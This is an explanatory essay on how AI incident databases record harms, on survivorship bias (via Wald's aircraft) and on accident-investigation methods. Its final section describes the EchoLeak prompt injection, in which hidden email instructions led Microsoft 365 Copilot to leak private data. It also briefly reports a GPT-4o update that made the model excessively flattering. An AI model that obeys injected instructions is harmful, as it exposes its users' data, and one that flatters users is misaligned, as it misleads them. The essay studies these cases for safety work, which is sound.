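# Learning safety standards from recorded AI incidents, and what the records leave out

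## What is an AI incident, and what does survivorship bias mean here?

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system plays a part in harm to people, property or the environment. Some definitions also include events that only came close to harm. Several organisations keep public collections of these events, called incident databases, so that engineers and lawmakers can see what has gone wrong and guard against it. Since before AI, people in many industries have written safety standards after a failure, once somebody has worked out why it happened. A safety standard here means any written requirement meant to prevent harm, whether a law, a technical standard or a company's binding rule.

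Commercial aviation is the usual model for learning from incidents. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) used it as the pattern for the AI Incident Database (AIID), one of the main public collections. McGregor's example of an aviation incident is a small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out. If the fire had burned a crew member, it would be called an accident. The fire is entered in a database as a case, and investigators examine the technical and human factors, then add their report to the case record. If they traced the fire to a cable that rubbed against a bracket, that would be the finding, and a requirement to inspect the cable at fixed intervals would be the rule.

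An event can lead to a safety rule through a record, an investigation and a finding, each of which depends on the step before it. If nobody records the event, investigators have no case to open. If nobody investigates, readers of the record know little more than that something happened. Without a finding, whoever writes the rule is guessing at the contributing factors, which are the conditions and actions that made the event more likely or made it worse. McGregor reports that aviation fatalities per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970 and credits part of the fall to this continual self-examination, but doesn't estimate how much.

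Public AI incident databases record incidents but provide little of the follow-up that should come after. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) instruct AIID editors to collect publicly documented allegations of harm, but the editors do not rule on every claim, so an AIID entry is more like an organized file of press reports than an accident report.

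### Incident, near miss and hazard

Which events get recorded depends on how an incident is defined, and the two most used definitions differ. The AIID defines an incident as an alleged event of harm or near harm in which an AI system had an important role. Editors apply a rough but-for test, asking whether the specific harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. An event counts as near harm only if the system helped set off a chain of events that could easily have ended in harm, and something outside the system stopped that chain.

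In its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal protections, or damage to property, communities or the environment. If the system could plausibly lead to such harm but has not, the event is a hazard. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* explains that this distinction follows existing standards and regulations, which tend to associate "incident" with a risk that has turned into harm and "hazard" with a risk that has not.

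A third term, "near miss", comes from older safety practice and means an event that could have caused harm but did not. "Hazard" is broader because a circumstance can be a hazard before anything has happened.

The AIID and OECD definitions can classify the same event differently. In one case, a caller clones the voice of somebody's relative and persuades the victim to send money, but a suspicious bank employee stops the transfer. Atherton and McGregor use this case in their guide and class it as near harm, which gets an incident number in the AIID, provided that the sources document the chain of events and the intervention. Under the OECD wording, the event is a hazard because the victim has lost nothing. One could also argue under this wording that the fright injured the victim's health, which would make the event an incident. The table applies both definitions to four versions of the scam.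 Only the AIID entry in the second row is a ruling from the guide; the other entries are a plain reading of the definitions.

| Version of the scam | AIID | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| The victim sends the money and loses it | Incident | Incident |
| A bank employee stops the transfer | Incident (near harm) | Hazard |
| The cloning service's own safeguard blocks the fake voice | Usually no incident | Probably neither |
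| A researcher shows that the service will clone anybody's voice; no fraud has yet occurred | "Issue", which editors keep apart from incidents | Hazard |

So two people using the two definitions will count different numbers of AI incidents for the same month, and both can be correct. The count is unsettled even within one definition. If the caller tries the same cloned voice on forty families, that could be one incident or forty. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the unanswered questions and notes that most legal definitions now in force are narrower still. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which counts near misses as incidents, found no consensus definition as of July 2025.

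The case for including near misses is strong when the records are used to write rules. The bank employee became suspicious in time by luck, and the contributing factors would have been the same if the suspicion had come too late. The OECD gives such events a separate label, so anyone who collects only what it calls incidents will miss them.

### Wald's aircraft

Survivorship bias is the error of treating the cases that got through some filter as if they were all the cases. It is one kind of selection bias, which arises when the cases people observe differ systematically from the cases that exist. The standard illustration comes from Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University during the Second World War. *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980) reprints his wartime memoranda on the problem. Ground crews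 could count the holes in the planes that came back, but not in the ones that went down.

His first worked example has 400 planes on a mission. Of these, 320 return without a hit, 32 with one hit, 20 with two, 4 with three, 2 with four and 2 with five. That makes 380, so 20 planes are lost. Someone judging a plane's chance of surviving a hit from the returning planes alone would see 60 that flew home with between one and five hits, and might conclude that hits do little harm.

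Wald assumes that every hit carries the same chance of survival, *q*, however many hits the plane has already taken, and he ignores sampling error. He then imagines the enemy firing dummy bullets, so that every plane stays in the air to be counted. With real bullets, only a fraction *q*² of the planes with two hits would return, so dividing the observed share of two-hit planes by *q*² recovers the share that the dummy bullets would have shown. The same goes for any other number of hits. Added together, these recovered shares must equal the share of planes that took any hit at all, which is 1 − 0.80 = 0.20:

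$$\frac{0.08}{q}+\frac{0.05}{q^2}+\frac{0.01}{q^3}+\frac{0.005}{q^4}+\frac{0.005}{q^5}=0.20$$

The solution is *q* = 0.851, so a hit brings a plane down about 15 per cent of the time. From this, Wald could also estimate that about 12 of the 20 missing planes fell to their first hit, 5 to their second and 3 to a later one.

In a separate, hypothetical example, 359 of 400 planes return with 202 hits between them, including 78 on the fuselage and 39 on the engines. The engines make up about 27 per cent of the exposed area but have only 19 per cent of the holes. If enemy fire falls evenly over the plane, some engine hits are missing from the sample because the planes that took them crashed. Wald estimates that a single hit on the engines downs the plane with probability 0.39, against 0.05 for the fuselage. Someone who judged by the holes alone would therefore protect the fuselage, where a hit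 is much less likely to down the plane.

That "if" matters because, as Wald points out, damage to returning planes cannot by itself show both where hits fall and how deadly they are. If all the holes on the returning planes are in one area, either the enemy never hits the rest of the plane or every hit there is fatal, and the data would be the same in either case. He needed information from outside the sample, and proposed getting it from the known dispersion of the guns or from test firing with dummy bullets.

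In the popular version of the story, officers want to armour the fuselage, where the holes are, and Wald tells them to armour the engines instead. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, looked for evidence of this and found only two vague passages in a memoir by W. Allen Wallis and the memoranda themselves, which are highly technical. Casselman softens the verdict in a postscript, because a later note by Wallis confirms that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits. Casselman also holds that Wald said nothing about what the military should do. This goes a little too far, since the comments at the end of the memoranda include a general remark that such results can guide the placing of armour, though this doesn't show Wald overruling the officers. Analysts did apply Wald's method to data from the Korean and Vietnam wars.

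### Where the comparison breaks, and what is missing

Wald's warning also applies to AI incidents, but the situation is nearly the reverse. He saw the successes, the planes that came back, and had to infer the failures. A reader of an incident database sees only failures, and only those that people noticed, reported and accepted as entries.

Wald also knew that 400 planes had taken off and that 20 had not returned. Nobody has either number for AI systems in general. He could work out from the shape of the plane how often each part ought to be hit, and there is no equivalent for the many things that people do with chatbots, hiring tools and driverless cars. Even the direction of the bias may differ. The deadliest hits were missing from his sample, whereas a database that relies on published reports probably leans towards dramatic events and misses quiet ones. (McGregor expects the incidents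 with the most reports to be the more damaging or the more sensational.)

Four different things are therefore absent from the records, and more reporting would help with some of them far more than with others.

*Unrecorded failures* are failures that happened but appear in no database. For example, a hiring tool might wrongly mark down applicants who have a gap in their work history. Each applicant would receive an ordinary rejection, and the employer would see a shortlist that looks fine. Sidhu and colleagues observe that companies which provide or deploy AI may be unable to detect such diffuse harms, in which case detection depends entirely on reports from the people affected. Some failures go unrecorded only because people lack a place or a reason to report them. Better reporting could therefore close a good part of this gap, but it would not help applicants who never suspect the tool.

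*Uninvestigated failures* are recorded, but their contributing factors remain unknown. The voice-cloning scam would often fall into this category. A newspaper story is enough for an entry, but it may not establish which service produced the voice, where the caller got the recording, or whether the service had a check that failed. Without those facts, a person drafting a standard cannot tell whether to aim it at cloning services, telephone companies or banks. Requiring logs and technical details on a reporting form helps, but someone with the skill and authority to investigate still has to read them.

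Incident records also leave out failure modes that have not yet occurred. A failure mode is a distinct way a system can fail, and each incident is an instance of one. The editors of the AI Incident Database give the example of small changes to street signs that can completely fool an image classifier. They did not count this as an incident because nobody had yet exploited the weakness. Rules written only from incidents would not address it until it caused a crash. Researchers had already demonstrated this weakness, but there may be others that nobody has thought of.

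Mandatory reporting cannot produce records of failures that have not happened. Systematically collecting near misses can provide an earlier first warning, and Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries do this while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. A failure mode with no entries may never have occurred, or it may have occurred many times without being recorded, and the data cannot show which. The term *unseen failure mode* covers both cases.

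The last thing missing is *the record of systems that worked*. McGregor's 2020 search of the AIID for "policing" returned 14 distinct incidents, but that count doesn't show how many police forces used the software or how often. If the figure doubled, the software might have become worse, or twice as many forces might have bought it. To know which, we would need the exposure, meaning the amount of use in which harm could have occurred. Aviation measures exposure in passenger miles.

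The records also leave out most successful safeguards. Under the AIID guide, a robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts as near harm, but a robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down usually does not. This rule is sensible for a database of harms, but it means that people who write standards seldom learn from the database which protections worked. More incident reports would not fix this, so operators would have to report how much their systems are used and what their safeguards caught, including in months when nothing went wrong.

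## How are AI incident databases built?

The people who build AI incident databases work mostly from news stories, and their rules for turning a story into an entry determine much of what anyone can later learn by counting entries. The AIID and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor have very different rules. Human editors write the AIID's entries, while language models sort the news for the OECD. Atherton and McGregor's guide has an example that can be followed through both databases, in which a local newspaper reports that a driverless taxi blocked an ambulance and a regulator later investigates.

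### The story in the AIID

A story reaches the AIID if someone submits it through a web form, which is open to anyone. The form asks for the page's address, title, author, publication date and full text, and for the date of the event. The submitter also labels the report an "incident" or an "issue" (a hazard without a qualifying event) and enters the incident number if the database already covers the event.

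An editor then files the story as a report, which is the AIID's term for a source document. In a second pass, the editor decides whether the report supports an incident ID, the numbered record of the event. The story has to meet the AIID's definition of an incident, describe a specific event and offer enough evidence to state the essentials without speculating. The ambulance story would normally pass, since the guide treats interference with emergency services as serious enough to qualify. A story about thousands of people who could not log in to a chatbot would fail, unless the outage had some consequence beyond inconvenience.

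Before creating a new incident number, the editor searches existing incidents by place, company, system and any distinctive phrase. If there is no match, the editor writes a cautious title and a description of about 500 characters, picks a date, and tags the developer, the deployer (whoever put the system to use), the people harmed and the systems involved. Where possible, the editor pairs a specific tag with a general one so that readers can look up either one company or its whole industry. An incident involving a Waymo car, for example, would be tagged both "Waymo LLC" and "Automated driving system developers".

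The AIID files later stories about the same event under the same number. The regulator's notice goes there too, because the database treats an inquiry, a lawsuit or a recall as a later stage of the original event. When McGregor described the database in 2020, incident 3, the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, already had 18 reports. His models were aviation and the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which gives each publicly disclosed computer security flaw an identifier and leaves others to score and study the flaws. At first the AIID's incidents had numbers but no titles, partly because McGregor doubted that companies and non-profits would agree on the wording.

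### The story in the OECD monitor

The OECD monitor gets its news from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same event into clusters. The monitor includes the ambulance story only if it belongs to a cluster that Event Registry has tagged with an AI-related concept, such as "self-driving car". The OECD is also developing a way for people to submit stories themselves.

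Two OpenAI language models then sort the clusters by their summaries. GPT-4o mini removes clusters that seem irrelevant, and the larger GPT-4o labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events. The same two models then classify each article by its own content, and the most common label among a cluster's articles overrides the cluster's earlier label. Suppose three newspapers covered the blocked ambulance and two of them mentioned no harm to the patient. If the models label those two articles as hazards, the whole cluster is labeled a hazard.

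A third model, o3-mini, uses three articles from different outlets to write the title and summary and to fill in details such as the country and the type and severity of harm. The OECD warns that it does not independently verify the information in the articles.

The last step is to check for duplicates. Software compares the new summary with those already in the monitor and picks out the ten closest. o3-mini then judges whether any of them belongs with the new one. If none does, the monitor gains a new entry.

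The monitor runs these steps once a day on events between one and four days old, and it adds articles to an entry for only four days. The OECD chose this window to capture the peak of media coverage, and it acknowledges that a later article will probably become a separate event. A story that develops slowly may therefore be split across several events. The table applies both sets of rules to four articles about the ambulance.

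| Article | AIID | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: a local paper reports the obstruction | New incident number | New entry |
| Wednesday: a national paper follows up | Second report under the same number | Added to the same entry |
| Three weeks later: a regulator opens an inquiry | Another report under the same number | Probably a second entry |
| A year later: a magazine surveys driverless taxis and emergency services | No new incident | Possibly a third entry |

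The duplicate check could still join the regulator's inquiry to the first entry, so the split is likely but not certain. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) give some idea of how much splitting happens in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. They searched the monitor for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, and found 77 entries. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained. For 2024, eight entries were reduced to one.

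Lawsuits brought many of these cases back into the news, so the topic may be worse than most, and it would be a mistake to apply the ratio to the whole monitor. Still, a similar search of the much smaller AIID gave only 12 matches for 2025, and six of those were individual cases. (The two searches were not identical, and the AIID's six include suicidal thoughts as well as acts.)

### What the totals count

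Mengesha and colleagues report 1,460 incidents in the AIID, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD monitor. They give no exact date for these totals, but other facts in the paper are as of May 2026. If the totals are taken at face value, the OECD has found about six times as many incidents as the AIID.

The AIID's and the OECD's totals are not directly comparable. The AIID's total includes near harm, which the OECD's incident total mostly leaves out. Adding the OECD's hazards doesn't fix this, because they also include dangers that have not led to any event. Each AIID number represents one event or occasionally a whole campaign, while each OECD entry represents a burst of news coverage. Some of those bursts concern no particular event, because the OECD's filters also let through trend stories and accounts of potential vulnerabilities.

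The databases also add entries at different speeds. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025) covers incident IDs 1153 to 1253, which the AIID logged between August and October 2025, or about 34 a month. The OECD gives two figures for its monitor on the same page, about 10 and 30 entries a day, without reconciling them. Even at the lower rate, the monitor would add about as many entries in ten days as the AIID did in those three months, mostly because the AIID relies on human editors, who work more slowly than the monitor's software.

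Adding the two totals would be no better, because the databases probably draw on much of the same news. Comparing one year with another in the OECD monitor is also risky, because the OECD used older machine-learning techniques until November 2024 and has been relabelling the earlier entries since. A change in the count around that date could therefore come from the method. Mengesha and colleagues still think either database gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, because they expect unreported harm to outweigh the duplicates. They may well be right, but readers cannot tell from two lower bounds which database has found more.

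The AIID's total also depends on a small number of people. The database had received 5,866 submissions when Mengesha and colleagues wrote. Of these, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, an average of 40 each, and the other 934 came from an unknown number of anonymous contributors. Most contributors come across an article and send it in. Some also set up keyword alerts or use translation software to cover news in other languages.

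The work is less evenly spread than an average of 40 suggests. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, looked up who had submitted the 657 incidents in the AIID on 5 May 2024. Daniel Atherton had submitted 149 and Khoa Lam 93, and both have also worked as editors of the database. Four named people had submitted about half the total. If one of them took a few months off or became more interested in deepfakes, the count would change even if the incidents happening in the world had not.

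### Three other collections

AIAAIC, short for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies", is the other large public collection compiled by hand. Agarwal and Nene submitted an incident to both AIAAIC and the AIID and found the procedures similar. In both, anyone may submit an incident, submitters get no reward, and someone reviews each entry before it appears.

AIAAIC has a broader scope. On the day when the AIID had 657 incidents, AIAAIC had 905, some of which were controversies rather than harms in the AIID's sense. Its entries for 2024 include scientific journals that published papers with AI-written introductions, which Agarwal and Nene do not count as an incident under the OECD's definition. They say that whether Adobe's use of competitors' images to train an image generator counts as an incident also depends on the definition.

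The AIID and AIAAIC databases have only six fields in common: number, title, description, date, developer and deployer. AIAAIC also records the country and industry, which the AIID did not at the time, and the AIID records the people harmed. AIAAIC publishes its list as an online spreadsheet but restricts its data on harms, the most important part for safety, to premium members, so outsiders cannot check it.

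The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify records from the AI Incident Database (AIID) by type of risk, cause and severity of harm. Simon Mylius, who leads this work, wrote about the approach in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, an April 2025 post on the AIID's blog. Because the tracker does not collect its own incidents, it and the AIID cannot serve as independent evidence that some kind of harm is rising.

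MITRE, the American non-profit that runs the CVE list, has a confidential scheme called AI Incident Sharing. Organisations submit incidents involving their AI systems, mainly attacks and other security failures, and participants receive anonymised accounts. Companies can therefore report failures they would not make public, but the public cannot read or count the accounts.

In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), McGregor recalls expecting companies and governments to collect incidents and share them with the AIID and one another. After eight years, this has not happened in the way he hoped. He thinks companies hold back mainly because a frank written account of a harm would help a plaintiff's lawyer, which is why confidentiality appeals to them. He advises governments to begin with security incidents, because they have long practice in sharing that data and companies resist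 it less.

### Sorting incidents by harm

A list of incidents is of limited use for drafting a standard until someone has sorted it. McGregor deliberately left the sorting to outside groups. The AIID began at the Partnership on AI, whose members include both technology companies and their critics, and he did not expect them to agree on one set of categories. The software therefore lets each group attach its own taxonomy, a fixed set of questions and categories, to the same numbered incidents.

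The best-known taxonomy of harm in the AIID comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. It uses a framework from CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm*, which separates tangible from intangible harm. Tangible harm is observable injury, loss or damage. People usually cannot directly observe intangible harm, such as a violation of someone's rights, and whether they recognise it often depends on their society's norms. Annotators also record whether the harm happened, nearly happened or has yet to happen.

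The MIT domain taxonomy, which the tracker uses, sorts incidents by the kind of risk instead. Its seven domains are discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, human–computer interaction, socioeconomic and environmental harm, and the safety and limitations of AI systems. CSET's annotators would mainly consider what happened to the patient in the blocked ambulance, but the MIT taxonomy would probably put the incident in the last domain regardless.

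Few taxonomies cover a whole database, and the most obvious reason is the labour involved. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, two CSET annotators classify each incident independently, peers review the result, and staff recheck a random sample. For 1,460 incidents, that means 2,920 classifications before peer review. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that CSET's taxonomy had been applied to 214 of more than 750 incidents, and a taxonomy of technical causes to 188. The database has nearly doubled in size since then, so annotators working at that pace would struggle to keep up with new entries.

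CSET mainly wanted to illustrate what annotation could do, not to classify every incident, so the share of tangible harms among the 214 incidents it classified may differ from the share among the rest. The AI Incident Database (AIID) has since tried to avoid partly applied taxonomies. According to its *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy*, it prefers taxonomies that someone has already applied to all the incidents they fit, which leaves the work of classification to whoever proposes the taxonomy.

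More annotators would not solve everything, because the news stories often lack the information they need. Under an earlier CSET taxonomy, annotators for the AI Incident Database classified 41 incidents as having caused harm and 15 as near misses, and could not tell whether harm occurred in another 44. Annotators also disagree. CSET reduced the disagreement by revising its definitions and examples several times, but some remained, which Paeth and colleagues attribute partly to the annotators' different cultures and personal experience.

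Language models make it practical to classify every incident, which is why the MIT tracker can cover the whole AIID. But they cannot supply facts that the stories leave out, and there is little evidence of how accurately they do this kind of task. Mengesha and colleagues compared their model-based tool with a panel of people on two questions and found that it differed from the people about as much as they differed from each other. They call this a sanity check because the test used too few cases to provide meaningful statistical evidence.

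### Cases that editors find hard

Paeth and colleagues, who had a combined seven years of experience with the AIID, also describe incidents that don't fit its structure well. An editor has to decide how to handle each one, and that decision changes the incident count.

Some AI systems cause the same harm repeatedly. A translation service that assumes every doctor is a man can make that mistake for any number of users. Reports of crashes involving the same driver-assistance software often lack the technical detail needed to tell the crashes apart, and investigators may treat a dozen as a group. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed a category for repeats called the "variant", a separate event that involves the same system as a known incident and has similar causes and harm. If the system is unknown in either event, Atherton and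 McGregor usually prefer a looser link between the two records. Editors may also give a repeat its own number when merging the records would hide an important difference, such as the location or official response.

Under the same guide, forty calls made with one cloned voice can count as one incident if a source presents them as a single operation by the same people with the same tools and purpose. A particular call may also have its own number if it has a documented victim and date that make it worth finding separately. Editors may not create extra records just because there were many targets. This is a reasonable way to run an archive, but it makes well-reported victims more likely to be counted individually than the rest.

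Some incidents are hard to date. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children went into foster care as a result. Paeth and colleagues note that nobody knows exactly when the faulty part of the algorithm came into use or when the harm to the families ended. In such cases, the AIID uses the date of the earliest documented harm. If no source gives that, editors use the date of a lawsuit or investigation, then the date of the first public report, and finally the publication date of the article they have. A chart of AIID incidents by month therefore partly reflects when people sued or newspapers reported the harm.

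Deciding what counts as an incident is even harder when a system affects many people but no single person can show an injury. Paeth and colleagues discuss a report that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud more often to viewers who already doubted the result. It is unclear whether any one viewer was harmed, though the effect on public debate could be serious. The AIID gave the case an incident number. Under the 2026 guide, a statistical finding without identifiable events counts as an issue, so an editor might well classify it differently today.

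Entries of this sort can make up most of a total. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that their 12 AIID matches for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful chatbot conversations. Two entries accounted for nearly all of these, one about OpenAI's own figures on users who showed signs of suicidal thinking and the other about an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm.

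Finally, editors often cannot be sure that AI was involved, or that the outcome would have been different without it. Atherton and McGregor warn that a detection tool's output may not be enough to state as fact that a video is AI-generated. Editors attribute the claim to whoever made it, and they may reclassify or remove the incident if later reporting undermines the claim, so the total can fall. Even when AI was clearly involved, as with the driverless taxi, editors have to ask whether a human driver would also have blocked the ambulance, and they cannot rerun the event to find out.

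The company that built or ran the system holds some of the missing facts, and a duty to report could lead it to disclose them. Paeth and colleagues caution that other facts are permanently lost because the operator logged too little or because somebody destroyed the logs.

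## How do investigators establish contributing factors?

Even if the logs of an incident survive and the company hands them over, an investigator still has to decide which of the thousands of facts in them are contributing factors. Investigators usually start with a counterfactual test, asking of each condition in turn whether the incident would have happened without it. AIID editors ask the same but-for question about the AI system.

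If a condition counts as a contributing factor whenever the accident would not have happened without it, far too many conditions pass the test. In McGregor's cockpit fire, a cable rubbed against a bracket. The fire would not have happened without the bracket, but it also would not have happened without the electric current, the oxygen in the cockpit or the airline's decision to fly that day. The test can also be too strict. If two worn cables sparked at the same moment, and either could have started the fire alone, removing one would not have prevented the fire, so neither cable passes.

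Comparing probabilities helps with the two cables. A condition *C* contributes to a harm *H* if, other things being equal,

$$P(H \mid C) > P(H \mid \text{not } C)$$

Before the flight, nobody could be sure that the other cable would spark, so each worn cable made a fire more likely. If *H* stands for a serious fire, this version also covers conditions that only made the harm worse, such as a tired crew that was slow to use the extinguisher.

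Oxygen makes a cockpit fire more likely, so investigators need some further reason to leave it out of the contributing factors. They usually pick departures from what is normal and conditions that somebody could change. An airline can inspect cables, for example, but it can't remove the oxygen from a cockpit. Whether a condition made the fire more likely is a question of fact, but investigators partly choose which of those conditions to report. Investigation methods differ mainly in how they guide that choice.

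### Three methods applied to one explosion

In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes the accident in enough detail to compare three methods on it. Operators were restarting the plant after a short stop to replace the catalyst pellets. They warmed the reactor with liquid ethylbenzene, which unexpectedly reacted with the pellets and gave off gas. An automatic system then closed the line to the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out of the line. The gas could no longer escape that way, the heating continued, and the pressure rose faster than the relief valves could handle. The blast hit two people working nearby.

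An analyst building a fault tree starts with the harm, called the top event, and works backwards. At each step the analyst writes down the immediate conditions that would produce the event above, and joins them with an AND gate if all are necessary or an OR gate if any one is enough. A simple tree for Moerdijk would have "reactor bursts" at the top. Below it, an AND gate would join "gas forms faster than the relief valves can vent it" and "gas cannot reach the flare". The gas forms because the liquid reacts with the pellets AND the heating continues. It cannot reach the flare because a high liquid level closes the line AND nothing reopens it.

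The analyst stops at conditions that need no further breakdown and looks for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of those conditions that are enough to cause the top event. This tree has only one, which consists of four conditions: the reaction, the continued heating, the high liquid level and the lack of a reset. A fault tree systematically records counterfactual claims, in this case that the reactor would have held if any one of the four had been absent.

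A fault tree also lets investigators calculate probabilities. If two conditions are independent and have probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the probability that both occur (an AND gate) is *p*₁*p*₂, and the probability that at least one occurs (an OR gate) is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂). If a valve sticks once in 100 uses and its alarm fails once in 50, they should fail together once in 5,000 uses. But if the same neglected maintenance programme covers both, they will fail together much more often. Leveson gives the Bhopal chemical disaster as an example of many layers of protection undermined by poor maintenance, flawed design and economic pressure.

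Analysts who use fault trees tend to find broken parts and missing barriers. Leveson objects that this suits older machinery, where accidents mostly came from failed parts. At Moerdijk, the protective devices worked as designed until the reactor gave way. An analyst can still draw the tree afterwards, as above, by including things that worked as intended. Before the explosion, however, an analyst would probably have left out the branch with the chemical reaction, because everybody at the plant believed the reaction was impossible. Her objection is therefore stronger against using fault trees to predict accidents than against using them to explain accidents.

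The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are active failures, meaning mistakes by people in direct contact with the danger. Others are latent conditions, which managers and designers may have created years earlier without any visible effect.

The aviation industry uses a similar checklist, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, summarise its four levels: unsafe acts, preconditions for unsafe acts, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. An analyst starts with what the operator did and works upwards. At Moerdijk, the unsafe act would be that operators raised the heat when it was already too high. The preconditions would be that nobody had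 trained them to start up the plant and that their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising. The unsafe supervision would be that managers had assigned people without the qualifications that the plant's own safety report required. The organisational influence would be that Shell had not properly followed its procedures for managing change.

HFACS uses the same categories every time, so analysts can apply it to hundreds of accidents and count how often a factor such as poor training appears. Those counts are useful to anyone drafting an industry-wide rule. But the analysis begins with somebody's unsafe act, so analysts tend to find human error first and treat the engineering as background. They can also identify few factors at the upper levels when investigators had good evidence about the crew and little about head office.

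**Systems analysis.** Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, a computer or a management team, acts on some process according to a picture of its current state, and feedback keeps that picture up to date. Accidents can happen when the picture is wrong, even if every part works. Her method for analysing accidents is CAST, short for Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory. (A related method applies the same ideas to systems that have not yet had an accident.)

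The analyst first sets out the events, then draws the control structure, from the machinery up to the regulator. For each controller, the analyst asks what it was responsible for, what it did, what information it had and why the action seemed reasonable at the time. This analysis makes the Moerdijk operators look much less careless. They expected alarms and pressure swings during a restart, and they thought the reactor was warming too slowly. The work instructions came from operators who lacked the experience to write them, and no safety engineer had reviewed them.

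At higher levels of control, Leveson finds that scientists had once shown the catalyst to be safe with ethylbenzene, but the catalyst's composition changed over the years and nobody tested it again. Other Shell plants had already had similar incidents, but special conditions there prevented explosions. Leveson can't tell whether that information never reached Shell's safety records, or whether the people at Moerdijk didn't look it up or didn't think it applied to them. Dutch regulators, short of resources, checked mainly that the company had the right documents.

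She sorts causes into three levels: the events themselves, the conditions that directly led to them, and the systemic reasons those conditions existed. The events are usually unique to one accident, but the systemic reasons recur across an organisation or a whole industry, so she thinks a rule aimed at those reasons will prevent the most harm.

CAST analysts tend to find poor information and bad management decisions, but they need evidence that many investigations never collect. Leveson has to guess at some of the management factors because the original investigators did not ask the designers and managers why they decided as they did. Almost every organisation has some place in the control structure, so analysts again face too many factors, now at a higher level. Leveson developed CAST, and she acknowledges that scientific comparisons with older tools are only beginning.

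The table gives one plausible main finding from each method, and the rule somebody might write from it.

| Method | Possible main finding at Moerdijk | Rule it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | The line to the flare closed while gas was forming | Redesign the line so that gas can escape when the liquid level is high |
| HFACS | Managers assigned unqualified operators to the restart | Set training and staffing requirements for restarts |
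| CAST | Nobody retested the catalyst after its composition changed | Require new tests whenever a material changes |

All three findings fit Leveson's account, and an investigator could combine them. A regulator who received only one would write a different rule depending on which one it was.

### A framework for AI agents

Ezell and colleagues adapted the human-factors approach to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers or computer terminals. They sort contributing factors into three groups.

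*System factors* are the features of an agent that stay the same from task to task. They include the training data, human feedback from training, the learning method, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the ordinary code that connects the model to its user and tools). In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up a supposed white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations, which the company traced to a change in the system prompt. Other system factors are harder to identify. When an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, even OpenAI could say only that several changes that had each looked beneficial might have combined to cause it.

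*Contextual factors* are specific to a particular incident: how the user worded the task, which tools the agent could use, and what information it took in. For example, an agent may have more access than it needs, or a web page it reads may contain hidden instructions meant to hijack it.

*Cognitive errors* are visible flaws in how the agent handled the task, and come closest in time to the harm. Ezell and colleagues divide them into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action. In their example, a coding agent adding payments to a website might overlook relevant existing code (observation), not grasp that a subscription means charging the customer every month (understanding), build its own card form when a safer one was available (decision-making), or leave out error handling (action). They stress that these terms describe behaviour and do not imply a humanlike mind.

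Investigators need different records for each group of factors. To identify system factors, they can use system documentation, logs of changes between versions, and scaffolding logs. For contextual factors, they can use the user's prompts, the web pages or emails the agent received, and details of its tools. For cognitive errors, the main evidence is the agent's responses, its actions, and its reasoning trace, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. Companies can see these traces, but the public usually cannot. Even a full trace isn't decisive, because the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer, as Ezell and colleagues note.

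They apply the framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would disclose private data without the user doing anything. The contextual factor is clear, since Copilot had access to an inbox where anybody could place text. The cognitive error is harder to establish, because Copilot may have mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user, or it may have recognized the text as malicious and complied anyway. These errors call for different remedies, and the public advisories do not contain the reasoning traces that might help tell them apart. Microsoft has since fixed the vulnerability, but outsiders cannot check how well the fix addresses the cause.

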